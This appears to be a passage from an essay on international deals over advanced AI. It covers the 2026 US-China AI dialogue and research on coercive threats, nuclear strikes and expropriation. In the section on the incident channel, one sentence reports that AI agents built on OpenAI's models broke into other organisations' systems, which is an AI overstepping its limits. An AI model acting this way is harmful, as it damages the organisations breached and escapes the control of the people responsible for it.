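A deal that depends on the threat of retaliation lasts only while the victim can still retaliate, and a growing lead in AI could end that ability. To hold the leader to its promise, rivals would need leverage that its lead doesn't erode, such as control over parts of the chip supply or a share of the licences that keep the leader's data centres running. Neither is certain to last, because a sufficiently advanced AI might help the leader build its own supply chain or bypass the hardware that enforces the licences.

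States have a reason to make binding agreements over advanced AI early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that some agreements are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will come out ahead. If two states each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, both may prefer a guaranteed 50 to the gamble. Once one of them has a 90 percent chance, it will want about 90, and once it has won, it may see no reason to share. Early agreement also gives states time to set up the inspections and build the hardware that a later promise would need.

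The case against early agreements is that governments in 2026 would be committing to terms without knowing what superintelligence could do, which resources would matter, or whether the thresholds they choose would still make sense in five years. The strongest states would write the terms and could lock in their current advantages. Mistakes would also be hard for a good government to correct, because the agreement would be designed to be hard for a bad government to escape.

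Interim agreements like Intelsat's are a possible compromise. States could first agree on a few terms they would probably want whatever happened, such as inspections and a ban on using AI to destroy one another, and set a date for renegotiating the rest. But an expiry date gives a state that expects to gain ground a reason to wait. The renegotiation would also have to come before one side was so far ahead that it could ignore the result, and nobody knows when a state would reach that point.

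### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China have been much more cautious than the proposed deals. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. They opened the current dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to continue it and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

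The U.S. and Chinese governments described their AI dialogue in almost the same words but gave it different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese version kept "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the next meeting would take place by November.

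The incident channel could still be useful. In the summer, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion wasn't deliberate. If states relied on sabotage to deter each other, a runaway agent inside a Chinese data centre might look like the first step of an American attack.

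The governments haven't said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious ones (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The White House accord is voluntary, so it can't make American companies do this. According to 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted the November round to define major risks and set deadlines for reporting, with consequences for failing to report (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

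Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives China's account, in which Xi makes a broader and vaguer call for cooperation to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

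Neither side gives up much by agreeing that people should make the largest military decisions. Both armies probably want that anyway, and an observer couldn't easily tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. The understanding may last simply because neither side would gain much by breaking it.

The United States has powerful leverage through its control of advanced chips, but it hasn't offered to relax that control in return for limits on Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules on renting such chips remotely. China objected, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation"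 of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The United States and China scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge, The Straits Times reported. Trump has about two years left in office, and nothing they have announced would bind his successor.

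## What larger samples of threats and seizures show

The deals with Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran are famous partly because they broke down. They help explain how deals fail, but they can't show how often threats work or how often a stronger party uses force. Political scientists have tried to answer those questions with larger samples and an experiment, though nobody seems to have compiled a sample of technology deals.

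### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded a material change from another state and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser left out cases where a state seized an island and then warned the owner to drop its claim, because the owner could comply by doing nothing. He also left out threats between countries already at war and threats against anyone other than a state. He kept bluffs and ultimatums that the sender hoped the target would reject, since the target might not have known the sender's intentions.

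Sechser counts a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met the main substance of the demands. Partial compliance doesn't count, and neither does a demand that the threatener later imposed by force. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatener had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
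| Threatener had the smaller military budget | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear-armed threatener, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other nuclear and non-nuclear pairings | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener mobilised or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Threatener did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

Pauly finds that strong states prevail only a third of the time, a lower rate than Sechser's overall figure. The figures are compatible because Pauly, who relies partly on Sechser's data, counts only threateners that outspent their targets. Sechser also includes 47 threats from states that spent less than their targets, and most of those worked.

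Pauly also cites three studies of American threats, which put the success rate at 18, 29 and 31 percent. These rates depend heavily on how researchers choose and score a few cases. The 29 percent is two successes in seven. The 31 percent comes from a 2003 volume. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), none of 15 prominent cases in that volume was a complete success, so its rate might be close to zero under Sechser's stricter rule.

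A success rate of one third doesn't by itself show that strength is a handicap, because *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) gives a rate of 35 percent for compellence in general. Sechser's comparison of stronger and weaker threateners is better evidence, but he warns that such simple comparisons don't rule out other explanations. For instance, strong states may make harsher demands.

The evidence on nuclear weapons is thinner. The 18.2 percent rate is based on only six successes, so one more would have raised it by three points. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) finds a 30 percent success rate for nuclear compellence. *Standoffs*, a book chapter covering more than 200 threats, concludes that nuclear-armed states are no more successful than others at compelling. None of these results suggests that a nuclear arsenal helps much.

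Threats with a show of force worked four times as often as threats without one. This is consistent with Pauly's assurance dilemma, which holds only that steps such as mobilising troops have a drawback, and the gain in credibility may outweigh it. States may also mobilise mainly when they are serious, in which case the target could be responding to their determination more than to the troops.

Sechser's rules exclude much of the pressure in the more recent cases, such as sanctions, tariffs and threats to companies. He also didn't record what happened to targets after they complied, so his data can't show how often threateners broke their promises, which a holder deciding whether to disarm would most like to know.

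### Why strength might make a threat fail

A target may fear that yielding will give it a reputation for yielding and invite further demands. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that a threatener can overcome this fear by asking for less or by paying the target. But strong states tend to underestimate how much yielding will damage the target's reputation, so they offer too little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target would lose 40 by refusing a demand and 20 by meeting it. The target also sees a 60 percent chance that yielding will bring further demands, which would mean losing another 50. Its expected loss from yielding is then 20 + 30, or 50, so it will refuse unless the threatener offers compensation worth at least 10. If the threatener thinks the target puts the chance of further demands at only 30 percent, it will estimate the target's expected loss from yielding at 35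 and see no need to offer compensation. The target will then refuse, even though it believes the threat.

Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland, which refused Soviet demands for territory and a naval base in 1939. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland lost about a tenth of its land. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

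In Sechser's account, a target resists in the hope of discouraging later demands. Cebul and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that the target may expect those demands whatever it does and so gain nothing by giving up what it has now. A threatener might satisfy Sechser's target with a payment, but it would have to give a target that expects endless demands a reason to believe they will stop.

Historical data can't easily separate these motives. Cebul and colleagues cite a later study in which Sechser found that targets were more likely to resist a threatener that was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project its power. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove they resisted because they feared later demands.

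### An experiment on power and restraint

Cebul and colleagues therefore measured people's fears directly. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Japanese-administered islands known as the Senkaku in Japan and the Diaoyu in China. If the United States refused, China would harass American forces in the East China Sea. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations if the United States agreed.

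The researchers randomly varied two facts in the story. Respondents read that either the United States or China had military superiority in the region. They also read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and had since either kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer. The first two questions had five-point scales and the third a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

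| Question | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of China's keeping its deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would China carry out its threat if the United States refused? | +0.40 | None detectable |
| Would China leave American forces alone if the United States agreed? | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| How firmly should the United States resist? | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so, as the assurance dilemma predicts, but the effect on the threat was about twice as large. Respondents saw a wider gap between the consequences of refusing and complying, so they became more willing to give in. The experiment supports the idea that power undermines assurances, but not the claim that power makes threats fail.

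The researchers estimate that keeping the earlier deal made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist China, and it did not weaken China's threat. This is encouraging for a strong state that wants a holder to disarm, because the state can build a record of restraint without giving up any of its power.

The effects were modest, though. China's record explained about 2 percent of the variation in how far people trusted its assurance, and its power explained less than 1 percent. The median respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat more believable. The researchers point out that if a target is already convinced of the threat, greater power might only make it more afraid of complying. A small country facing the United States is probably closer to that position.

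Respondents were also ordinary citizens of a superpower, considering whether to concede islands that another country administered. They had no reason to fear, as Qaddafi did, that a wrong guess would get them killed. The researchers argue that assurances should matter at least as much to officials, because officials think further ahead than the public does. That is plausible, but this survey didn't test it.

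Evidence from real crises gives the theory less support. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a dissertation based on more than 124,000 archival documents, catalogues American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on the idea that costly signals make threats work, and on theories about reputation and assurances.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Since the Second World War, states have sometimes tried to destroy a rival's nuclear technology instead of bargaining over it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The table is based on the longer history in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which predates the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

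| Whose programme | Who attacked it | Who seriously considered an attack but held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991, 1993 and, with Britain, 1998 | |
| Iran | Iraq, several times from 1984 | |
| Israel | Iraq, 1991 (the missiles missed) | Egypt, 1967; Libya, after 1981 |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | |
| China | | United States, early 1960s; Soviet Union, 1969 |
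| South Africa | | Soviet Union, 1970s |
| Pakistan | | India, several times in the 1980s |
| India | | Pakistan, 1984 |
| North Korea | | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 |

Five states' programmes were attacked. Other governments seriously considered attacking five more but did not, though some came close. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but her government called it off at the last minute.

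Fuhrmann finds that attacks are more likely when the two states have fought before and when the target is highly authoritarian. He and Kreps also find that fear of retaliation doesn't generally deter attackers, which is surprising given the events of 1994 in Korea. Fuhrmann also writes that the likely military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea. One possible explanation is that the dataset includes attacks that governments only considered, and the threat of retaliation may stop a government from carrying out an attack without stopping it from planning one.

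In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined how much 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's programme. Peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks did less, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's programme, and set back production by a few months.

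The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single main facility. An attacker that waits for clearer evidence of danger may face several sites, some of them hidden. But an early attack is the hardest to justify under international law.

Even the delay from an early attack is hard to measure, because nobody can say for certain how far the program would have got without the attack. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981. According to the Belfer Center, this prompted a much more determined effort to build a bomb, and Iraq was on the threshold of one when the 1991 war interrupted it. The attack may have forced Iraq onto a slower technical route while making it try harder.

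### When a company's investment can't be moved

Companies were making deals under threat long before governments began making demands of AI developers. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company has a strong bargaining position before it invests, because the host government wants its money and skills. Once the company has built a mine or an oil field, it can't move the investment elsewhere, so the government can demand better terms.

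Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and then earns 30 a year for ten years, after running costs. Ignoring interest, a company won't build it unless taxes leave it at least 10 a year. Once the mine is open, the company can't take back the 100 it spent, so it would rather stay for 1 a year than leave with nothing. The government can now raise its annual take from 20 to 29, or seize the mine if it can run it without the company.

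Many governments did seize foreign businesses. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted more than 500 acts of expropriation in developing countries between 1960 and 1979, with a peak of over 80 in 1975. In a later study, Michael Minor counted only a few a year in the early 1980s and almost none by the end of the decade. Expropriation revived on a smaller scale in the 2000s, notably in Venezuela and Bolivia. Since 2023, Russia has put several Western companies' local businesses under state management.

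Governments probably seized less foreign property in the 1980s because many had already taken the oil fields and mines they wanted, not because they had come to respect property more. They had also become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, which let them collect much of the value without running the business. After the debt crisis of 1982, they needed new investment too.

Kobrin found in 1987 that, unlike mining companies, manufacturers didn't steadily lose leverage. A company that keeps bringing in new technology still has something to withhold, and a seized factory may be of little use without that technology. This helps to explain why TSMC is harder to exploit than a copper mine, and why Anthropic's future models gave it more leverage than the copies it had already delivered.

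Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall (1994) modelled such a relationship in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. A company invests in each period, and the host government can seize the output. If it does, the company never invests there again. The deal is self-enforcing only if the government always expects more from future payments than it could gain by seizing the output now.

A simplified version shows how this limits investment. Let T be the yearly payment to the government, R a year's output and δ, as before, the weight on next year's income. As in Fearon's repeated game, the government must earn at least as much by keeping the deal as by breaking it, so T must be at least (1 − δ) × R. If output is 100, the government needs at least 10 a year when δ is 0.9 and at least 40 when δ is 0.6.

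Suppose the company can spend 65 to produce 100, or 30 to produce 60. The larger project earns more, 35 rather than 30, but a government with a δ of 0.6 would need a payment of 40, and the company would lose money. The smaller project requires a payment of only 24, so the company invests less than it would if it could trust the government.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company can do better by investing little at first and paying the government late. Moving a payment from year one to year five means it discourages seizure in every year until then, rather than only in the first. As the promised payments come closer, the government has more to lose from seizure, so the company can safely invest more. The company will keep paying only while its own future profits are worth more than what it would save by leaving.

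### Threats and deals that leave no record

Strength may be most effective when no threat is needed. A weak state that knows what its powerful neighbour wants may comply before hearing an ultimatum. Sechser's rules exclude such cases because they involve no explicit demand, so the recorded success rate understates what strength can achieve.

Suppose a strong state has 300 disputes, and in half of them the other side gives way without a threat. The strong state makes threats in the remaining 150, and the other side complies in 54. A researcher who counts only threats would record a success rate of 36 percent, although the strong state got its way in 204 disputes, or 68 percent. Weak states seldom get their way without a threat, so this difference could account for much of the gap between strong and weak states' recorded success rates, even if strength never made a threat less effective.

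Another kind of selection makes the recorded success rate too high, because states avoid threats that they expect to fail. *Coercion, Survival, and War* notes that in theory American coercion should always succeed, since the United States should try it only when it expects the target to yield. The threats on record therefore probably succeeded more often than threats against randomly chosen targets would. Weak states have to be especially careful about whom they threaten, which may inflate their success rate most.

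Comparisons with deterrence have similar problems. Sechser cites two studies in which deterrent threats worked 50 and 59 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the compellent threats in his own data. But Lebow and Stein (1990) argue that deterrence successes are hard to identify, because a state that didn't attack may never have intended to. Counting such states as deterred inflates the success rate, so the real gap between deterrence and compellence may be smaller than these figures suggest.

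The records also omit the attacks and expropriations that fear prevented. If a government abandons a nuclear programme because it expects to be bombed, no attack is recorded, so the records understate how much the threat of attack achieves. Likewise, when investors stay out of a country because they expect to lose their property, the number of expropriations understates the danger.

Deals that hold attract less study than deals that collapse, which makes deals made under threat look more fragile than they are. In the 1970s and 1980s American pressure helped to end nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Both depended on American protection, and neither has built a bomb since, but commentators cite them far less often than Libya. Some deals that seem to have held just haven't broken yet, which can make deals look more durable than they are. In 2010 a researcher would probably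 have counted both Ukraine's and Libya's deals as successes.
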